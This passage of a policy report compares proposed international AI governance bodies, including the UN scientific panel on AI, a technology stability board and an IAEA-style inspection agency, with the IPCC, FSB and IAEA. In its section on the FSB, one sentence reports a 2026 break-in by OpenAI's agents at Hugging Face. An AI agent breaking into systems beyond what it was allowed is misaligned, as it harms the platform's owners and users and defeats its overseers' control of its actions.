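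If income moves from wages to the owners of AI, governments that depend on taxing labour also lose revenue, and most of the new profits would arise in the few countries where the AI companies operate. The Panel lists this among the challenges of concentrated AI development and among the subjects that may need deeper study, but does not estimate the loss. It is more definite about measurement, and expects AI's economic effects to remain hard to track unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give those systems more access to data. This comes close to a recommendation, and it matches what British and American economists have been asking for in their own countries.

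### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which the Panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among some 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

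The Dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs but no commitments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, gaps in computing power and skills decide which countries benefit, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few, if any, delegations would dispute these points, and none of the four deals with displaced workers.

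The written submissions before the meeting showed a clearer division. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The governments' choice makes sense, because a labour ministry that can't produce monthly unemployment figures needs statisticians more than it needs a safety standard.

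The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Before then, the Panel plans to publish briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. It may add others, but none on jobs is planned so far. The General Assembly will decide in its 2027–28 session whether the arrangement continues.

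### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments (195 in recent years), and volunteer scientists write its reports. Like the UN's AI panel, the IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own.

Each IPCC assessment cycle starts with governments agreeing on the outline of the reports. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, and they have to answer every comment. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments, or more than 330 per author.

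In an unusual final stage, delegates from the member governments go through the short summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on each sentence. Authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole without editing them. A cycle normally takes five to seven years, but the sixth, which the pandemic delayed, took nearly eight.

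Politicians and technologists have proposed an AI equivalent of the IPCC since at least 2018, when Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then the leaders of France and Canada, announced an international AI panel modelled on it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a similar panel in September 2023. A month later, so did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, in the Financial Times. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a report for people designing a similar body on drug-resistant infections, cites a proposal by Bak-Coleman and colleagues for a panel on digital technology in general. It also notes that the IPCC has inspired bodies on biodiversity and chemical pollution.

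### Speed against review

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review, which the AI panel lacks because it must report every year. Climate scientists can wait because the physics of warming doesn't change between reports, but AI exposure scores can be out of date within a year. The IPCC is slow even with urgent requests. Governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018.

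The AI panel took about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Its account of the process mentions no outside review, and it planned to consult more experts afterwards. An economist reading a draft would probably have queried the 1.2% figure and the comparison between America and Denmark. Despite the short schedule, the evidence wasn't especially recent. The 15% figure for young Americans rested on data that were a year old when the Panel published it, and Brynjolfsson's team replaced the figure the following month.

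At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres promised that the Panel would be the world's "early warning system and evidence engine" (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). An annual report can provide evidence much better than early warning. It suits some slow-changing questions about the transition, such as how displaced workers fare after ten years or how heavily each country's budget depends on wages. Entry-level hiring changes too quickly for an annual report, and the Stanford lab already updates its figures on that monthly. The resolution lets the Panel publish thematic briefs whenever it likes, so it could publish a short labour brief two or three times a year and reserve long reviews for the slower questions.

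### Company secrets

Climate scientists mostly work with evidence that anyone can check. Weather stations and satellites belong largely to governments, and research groups publish the output of their climate models so that others can compare them. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, but the company publicly cast doubt on it for years. This delayed political action more than research, because university researchers could reach the same results without Exxon's files.

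ChatGPT's usage logs are not public. An economist who wants to know how many insurers use AI to settle claims has to ask the insurers or the companies that sell it to them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share, and that there is no common standard for analysing usage records without compromising privacy. Because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research, its work is also limited by what companies have released.

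This is the weakest part of the IPCC comparison, and copying the IPCC's procedures more faithfully would not help, because more rounds of review can't add data that no reviewer has seen. It might help if the countries where the companies are based required them to report, or at least if the Panel asked every developer to fill in a standard form for usage statistics. The Panel can't compel them to answer, but it could easily publish a list of the companies that declined.

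### Do experts have to agree first?

The IPCC can state firmly that people are warming the planet because nearly all climate scientists agree. Experts on AI and work make forecasts for the next five years that differ by a factor of ten or more. The Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect members to endorse every point.

The IPCC also started without scientific agreement, so the lack of agreement about AI is a weaker objection to a panel than it looks. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC thought that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. In 1995 it judged that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate, and in 2007 it called human emissions the "very likely" cause of most of the recent warming. Research on AI and young workers is at a similar stage to climate science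 in 1990. Economists have found a gap in the data but can't yet say how much of it AI caused. A panel that tracked this question from one report to the next would be useful well before anyone could settle it. But the IPCC's progress from 1990 to 2007 took 17 years, and a government facing Korinek's aggressive scenario would have about five.

The Panel could immediately adopt the IPCC's way of expressing uncertainty. The IPCC uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" only for at least 90%, and it rates its confidence in a finding by the amount of evidence and how well that evidence agrees. The Panel's economic findings carry no such ratings, so readers can't tell how much weaker the evidence is for some claims than for others.

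### Who owns the findings

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for governments to dispute a summary they helped to write. It also gave the 1990 report unusual weight in the negotiations that led to the UN climate convention two years later. But it lets politics influence the text. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries by income from a summary on cutting emissions, because the grouping might have affected arguments about who should pay. Governments would be just as tempted to remove a similar chart for AI, showing which countries collect tax on profits and which lose wages.

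The AI panel's members publish without government approval. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a council of advisers would review the report, add dissenting footnotes and change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Under this proposal, no single country could block a sentence, as one can at the IPCC, but a two-thirds majority could still outvote the scientists who wrote it. That seems worse than requiring consensus and giving the authors a veto.

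A panel needs more than freedom from governments to be independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel has yet to explain how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. In February, Britain had asked members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Doing so would be an easy first step.

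For now, the Panel is probably better off without government approval of its text. The IPCC's summaries informed a treaty negotiation in which governments needed an agreed set of facts. No such negotiation exists for AI and jobs, so approval would slow the Panel down with little benefit. Helping to write the text also does not guarantee that a government will stay. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

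### The International AI Safety Report

The UN's report followed a similar one, a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had cited the IPCC as his inspiration. Bengio has chaired the earlier report from the start. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had more than 100 contributors and came out in February.

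Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Its writers had full discretion over the content, but they depend on one government for staff because their secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute. That government wants its economy to adopt AI quickly.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
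|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Two UN agencies, 1988 | General Assembly, 2025 | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 |
| Who picks the authors | Scientists whom governments elect | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | The chair's team |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No, but their nominees advise |
| Time between full reports | Five to seven years | One year | About one year |

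The two AI reports overlap a good deal. The UN panel adopted the Safety Report's central idea, the "evidence dilemma", which is that policymakers who wait for proof may get it too late to act. Both reports describe early signs of trouble for young workers and no clear effect on overall employment. A minister shouldn't count their agreement as two independent opinions, because Bengio leads both groups and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly.

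The Safety Report goes deeper into dangerous capabilities and how developers manage them. The UN panel also covers health, farming, languages, children's rights and the position of poorer countries, and it answers to a body in which all of those countries have a vote. The UN panel could sensibly leave most of the technical risk assessment to the Safety Report, which would give it room to spend more than two pages on the economy.

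### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At his closing press conference, he asked them only to "begin discussions", FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.

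Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres spoke of common terms, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. He also wants independent checks on advanced models, which would need a body with the staff and the right to carry them out. The plan he described covers safety but not unemployment or tax.

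Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history") describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres hopes a new fund for AI capacity in poorer countries will attract about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors. Split evenly among the 134 countries of the G77, the UN's bloc of developing nations, $3 billion would give each about $22 million, less than two years of the British AI Economics Institute's budget.

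Some governments responded warmly. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and the summit's co-host, wants buyers to have the right to switch off the AI systems they purchase. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call on AI security before they can sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government have signed the Paris Call. Norway and Finland call for control of the most advanced models in another appeal, which 32 states and the European Commission support.

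The United States sent a senior diplomat, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either the United States or China. At the New Delhi AI summit in February, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that the United States and 85 other countries signed the summit's declaration, but its measures were voluntary. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

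## The proposed Technology Stability Board and the Financial Stability Board comparison

In mid-September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told Bloomberg that a "technology stability board" along the lines of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The FSB is an international body in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies look for dangers to the financial system and agree on rules to reduce them. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

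### What Canada has proposed

Carney spoke during a week of public alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of both had called for slower development. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that the board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended.

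Canada appears not to have published a charter, budget or member list for the board. Solomon discussed the idea with G7 ministers and held a separate meeting on AI safety with G20 ministers. The choice of group matters because China belongs to the G20 but not the G7.

On the day Solomon described the board, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway and South Africa, called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

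The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. They discussed how to share information and respond quickly to cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Common methods would be a useful start, since Japan can't rely on a Canadian test of a model unless both countries test in the same way. Jiji Press did not report any decision on a board.

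Carney raised AI with President Xi Jinping in November, but Canada's account of the meeting included no mechanism or timetable for cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December, when the board did not yet exist, Solomon said the matter had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". Asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

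The board Solomon describes would deal with safety and leave out jobs, wages and taxes, but it could still help a labour ministry indirectly. If its testers found in March that a model due out in May could settle insurance claims without supervision, the ministry would have two months' notice. To give that notice, the board would have to test models on ordinary office work as well as on hacking and biology, and share the results with officials outside the security services.

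### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman made a similar proposal three years earlier in *The AI power paradox* (2023), which calls for at least three international arrangements. One is a scientific panel like the IPCC, and the UN has since created a weaker version of it. Another would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. The third is a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to prevent or respond to AI crises. The board would work through national regulators and also deal directly with AI companies, much as financial authorities deal with the biggest banks.

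Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have more power than the FSB, which can't give orders to national authorities. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model for anyone to download, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) explains why finance looked like a good model. International financial bodies work "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises financial stability as a public good. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman write that Washington and Beijing both regard AI as a contest that one of them will win. It's hard to see how a board could stay above geopolitics if its two most important members thought that way.

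### A coalition led by the United States

At a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called instead for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international testing forum. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition but that the lunch produced no binding commitments. It relies on two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. The leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

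This plan's advantage is that the United States already has legal authority over most of the leading companies. A coalition of its allies would also be easier to assemble than a body that included China. But the other members would have little influence over the rules, and China would have no reason to follow them. Trump's speech in September did not strictly rule out a coalition under American control, but his government has shown little interest in leading one that restrains American firms.

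Rivals suspect the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said in September that the companies calling for a slowdown were those "at the top of the class", which would stay there if everyone else slowed down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw a "red flag" in Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez has his own commercial interests. Canada's government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn, so a board that Canada helped to found might have to judge a company that Canada finances.

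### How the Financial Stability Board works

The FSB grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how national supervisors could work together better, and he recommended creating the Forum. G7 ministers approved it in February 1999 and it first met that April, according to the FSB's history. The Forum did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. In November of that year, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, called for it to admit more members, and in April 2009 they refounded it as the FSB with a broader mandate.

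The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is still a light organisation, with a few dozen staff in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups (FSB, 2026). Members decide by consensus, and the charter creates no legal obligations.

The FSB's list of the most important banks shows how a body without legal power can change what banks do. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors write common standards, scores large banks on 13 indicators of things such as size, complexity and cross-border business. Each November the FSB uses the scores to publish a list of banks sorted into five "buckets". Depending on its bucket, a bank must hold extra capital equal to between 1% and 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. This capital is mainly shareholders' money, which can absorb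 losses. National authorities impose the requirement, and increases take effect 14 months after the list is published, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

The 2026 list, published on 25 November, has 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, which raised its capital buffer from 1.5% to 2%. For a bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, the same move would mean another €4 billion of capital, which gives banks a reason not to become bigger or more complicated. The FSB tries to keep the top bucket empty as a further deterrent, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) ("The list of the world's most important banks is out"). The Federal Reserve sets the buffers for American banks itself, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*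 (2026).

An AI board could use this method by sorting models according to what they can do in tests and attaching stricter requirements to each higher level, such as longer outside testing or tighter security. Before training a model, developers would then know what requirements they would face if it reached the next level. Each country's regulator would enforce the requirements on that country's companies.

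The FSB also relies on peer review. Members agree to let officials from other countries examine how well they have carried out the standards, and the FSB publishes the results. In October 2026 it published a review of how governments would provide temporary funding to a failing bank while the authorities restructured it. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the reviewers still found gaps 17 years after the FSB's founding.

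### The FSB's own work on AI

The FSB is already working on AI in finance. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, and "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. They cover how a firm governs AI as a whole and how it manages each stage of development and use. The FSB delivered the final version to the G20 in October, which is quick for an international body. However, FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) points out that the practices were not written to tackle the risks of frontier models.

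Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and current chair of the FSB, warned G20 finance ministers about those risks in a letter dated 28 August. He wrote that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and that many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (empty machines), according to Muncaster's (2026) *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

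Bailey also expressed concern in the letter about the combination of borrowing, high share prices and growing cross-investment between AI companies and large technology firms, according to Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*. If those investments collapsed, the harm could spread to lenders and pension funds, and then to jobs unrelated to AI. The FSB is well placed to monitor this part of the transition because bank supervisors can see who has lent to whom. The G7's finance ministers also plan exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

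The FSB's AI work also shows that American officials will cooperate internationally in some circumstances. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, asked for the report on AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee that oversaw the sound practices. But the practices are voluntary guidance for firms that want to use AI, and a board that could hold back an American company's model would meet far more resistance.

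### Banks had supervisors before they had the FSB

When the G20 refounded the FSB, every member already had officials who could inspect a bank, demand its records, fine it and, in the worst case, close it. The FSB had to persuade these officials to use their powers in similar ways. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former chief of staff at the OECD, argues that the Basel Committee works because its members have roughly the same mandate. AI has no equivalent, since few countries have an AI ministry and the existing ones can't investigate or punish companies.

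Bailey made a similar point in his August letter, writing that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei* ("Advanced AI threatens global financial stability, warns Bank of England chief"). The European Union comes closest to having a supervisor, because its AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent. Canada, which is proposing the board, has an AI safety research institute but appears to have no regulator that could stop a release, so it would have no domestic body to carry out the board's decisions.

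Large banks are also spread across more countries than AI companies. The 29 banks on the FSB's list have their headquarters in ten countries, including eight in the United States, five in China and four in France. Each of these governments accepted limits on its own banks partly because the others did the same, so that no country's banks could undercut the rest. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so if 20 other countries offered to restrain their own AI developers in return for American restraint, they would be offering very little.

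The banking crisis also gave governments an urgent reason to agree. In late 2008 they were rescuing banks with public money, and they could see that one country's failures had damaged the others. The AI incidents of 2026, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, have led to statements and meetings, but their costs have been far smaller. An economic shock from AI might not create the same urgency either. Hiring of young Americans, for example, has fallen slowly, and no single week of that decline would have brought leaders to an emergency summit.

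### The case for starting with a light body

The lack of supervisors could be a reason to found the board sooner. A secretariat of 30 people does not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Forum first met two months after ministers approved it, and the G20 took five months to turn it into the FSB. IPS Journal gives other examples of governments moving quickly, such as when they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

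The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is the most encouraging precedent. Almost no country then had an agency that collected and analysed reports of suspicious payments. The Task Force recommended measures against money laundering and sent teams to check whether countries had adopted them. Today most countries have such an agency. A technology board could do the same for AI. Its reviewers might ask each member whether any of its officials could order a developer to hand over test results, delay a release, or report a serious incident. If a country's officials could do none of these, the board would publish that finding and advise the country on which powers to create first.

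Peer review works best when a bad result has consequences. When the Task Force lists a country for weak controls, banks become wary of payments from it, which hurts its businesses. A country without AI developers would lose little from a poor report on its AI supervision. More useful pressure might come from the countries where companies sell their models. Foreign banks have to follow local rules to operate in New York or London, and Macron has suggested a similar condition for AI. If Europe, Japan, Britain and Canada all refused to admit untested models, companies would have a strong commercial reason to submit to tests, even if Washington stayed outside the board. But a company might keep its best models at home, leaving firms in those countries with weaker ones.

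A country under review by a technology board should not be able to block the board's findings. Members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", according to IPS Journal, so that a single government can't veto a report. A technology board would need the same rule because its first reviews would probably embarrass nearly every country.

The Forum's record is a reason for caution. It started quickly and its members already had strong supervisors, yet it had been discussing financial risks for nine years when the worst crisis in decades hit. The Task Force's network of agencies took more than a decade to spread. A light technology board founded in 2027 might have competent national supervisors to work with by the late 2030s. That would be in time for Korinek's baseline scenario but about ten years too late for his aggressive one.

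### What governments were willing to sign in November

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gives some idea of what governments and companies will accept now. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway launched it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models from different companies.

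The commitments are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The FSB's standards are not legally binding either, so the lack of regulators matters more than the text's lack of legal force. When the FSB publishes its list, supervisors in ten countries turn it into a requirement for particular banks. If a signatory of the Paris Call skipped an independent test, most of the governments involved would have no official whose job was to object.

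By late November, 18 national leaders had signed, up from six. The original signatories did not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed even though their own government did not, so they are prepared to promise foreign governments things that Washington has not asked for, though they can withdraw whenever a promise becomes expensive.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives the idea of a technology board another chance. Bailey supports Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to put AI at the centre of the presidency, and wants more international testing and access to the newest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* ("Bank of England chief's warning about artificial intelligence"). The G20 turned a weak forum into the FSB in 2009, but the G20 works by consensus, and the United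 States was then among the countries asking for change.

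## An international inspection agency and the IAEA comparison

A technology stability board could publish an embarrassing report about a country, but it would have no right to send inspectors into its data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the right to send inspectors into nuclear plants to check that governments aren't diverting uranium or plutonium into weapons. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and AI executives have proposed a similar agency for AI.

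Most proponents of an international AI inspection agency want to prevent catastrophes, and their plans hardly mention unemployment. The idea still matters for the economic transition, because governments that agreed to slow AI down, partly to give workers time to adjust, would need a way to check on each other. The IAEA's founders also combined inspection with a promise to share nuclear technology, and countries without leading AI companies need similar access to AI.

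### Help in exchange for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in 1953, and it opened in Vienna in 1957. Under its founding statute, a country can ask for nuclear material, equipment and training for a civil project such as a power station. In return, inspectors check that the country doesn't use this help for military purposes. Under the American plan, the agency would have served as a bank of nuclear material, but most countries bought reactors and fuel directly from the United States, the Soviet Union or other suppliers.

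The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, greatly broadened the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, including any they produced themselves. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China don't have to accept the same inspections. Each offers the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The agency's conclusions about these five countries for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

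Sharing the technology was risky in itself. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### How the inspectors check

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with a declaration in which a government lists what nuclear material it has and where. The government also has to tell the agency about any new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Each plant keeps accounts of its material. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 517 kg, they have to judge whether measurement errors could explain the missing 3 kg.

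Inspectors can't remeasure everything at every visit, so they seal containers to show whether anyone has opened them and install cameras in storage areas. They also swab surfaces, because tiny particles can reveal what a plant has been making. Some visits are scheduled and others come at short notice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about access to AI models, explains that the IAEA can start a special inspection if the evidence is still inconsistent.

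The IAEA plans its visits around "significant quantities", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. Inspectors aim to detect that this much is missing before a country could turn it into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks, or one to three months if it is still in used fuel |
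| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks, or one to three months if it is still in used fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months |

The choice of significant quantity affects the cost of inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

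In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, but it could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

The agency's inspectors can't punish a country that breaks its agreement. The 35 countries on the IAEA's board vote on whether it has done so, with no vetoes, and the board must report a violation to the UN Security Council. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history. The board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but didn't report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto sanctions there. At the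 pace METR has recently measured, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow about 18-fold in those 15 months.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the damaged sites since, saying the strikes made safe access impossible. In November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

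### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but it ran a secret weapons programme for a decade without the IAEA noticing (Baute 2004, *Timeline IRAQ*). Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992) reports that the areas Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. Much of the secret work went on in other buildings there.

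After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and within months Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. That was about 40 significant quantities, at ten tonnes each. One early clue was that a factory at Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, had needed far more electricity than that work would require. Iraq had built it to enrich uranium with huge magnets.

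The safeguards of the 1980s relied on countries to declare everything. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baute thinks Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha from inspectors with those powers.

South Africa was more of a success. It had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, but took them apart before it accepted inspections in September 1991. Over the next two years, inspectors made 22 missions to the country and carried out more than 150 inspections, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). They used thousands of old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium one plant could have produced, and found that South Africa's declared amount was consistent with the estimate. They also concluded that all the highly enriched uranium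 from the weapons programme was back under civil control. The government let them visit every facility they asked to see.

The inspectors had not discovered the weapons programme themselves. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* says that South Africa's first declaration left it out. In 1992 the IAEA reported discrepancies in the uranium accounts but no sign of weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, and the government's cooperation explained the discrepancies.

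### What an AI agency would inspect

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect projects that used more than a certain amount of computing power and test whether they met safety standards.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an agency that would check governments instead of companies and certify countries whose regulators enforce agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips. Aviation already works in a similar way. A UN agency audits national aviation authorities, and the United States can bar airlines from adding flights if their home countries have poor oversight.

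Trager's agency would need few inspectors, and none of them would have to enter a data centre. But few countries yet have an AI regulator for it to certify. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell which AI model helped to design a product.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Trager and others, describes four types of body. The first would build scientific consensus, as the UN's AI panel now tries to do. The second would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third would develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. The IAEA both inspects and shares technology. If separate bodies did the inspecting and sharing for AI, a country could accept the shared models and refuse inspection,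 unless the founders made access depend on it.

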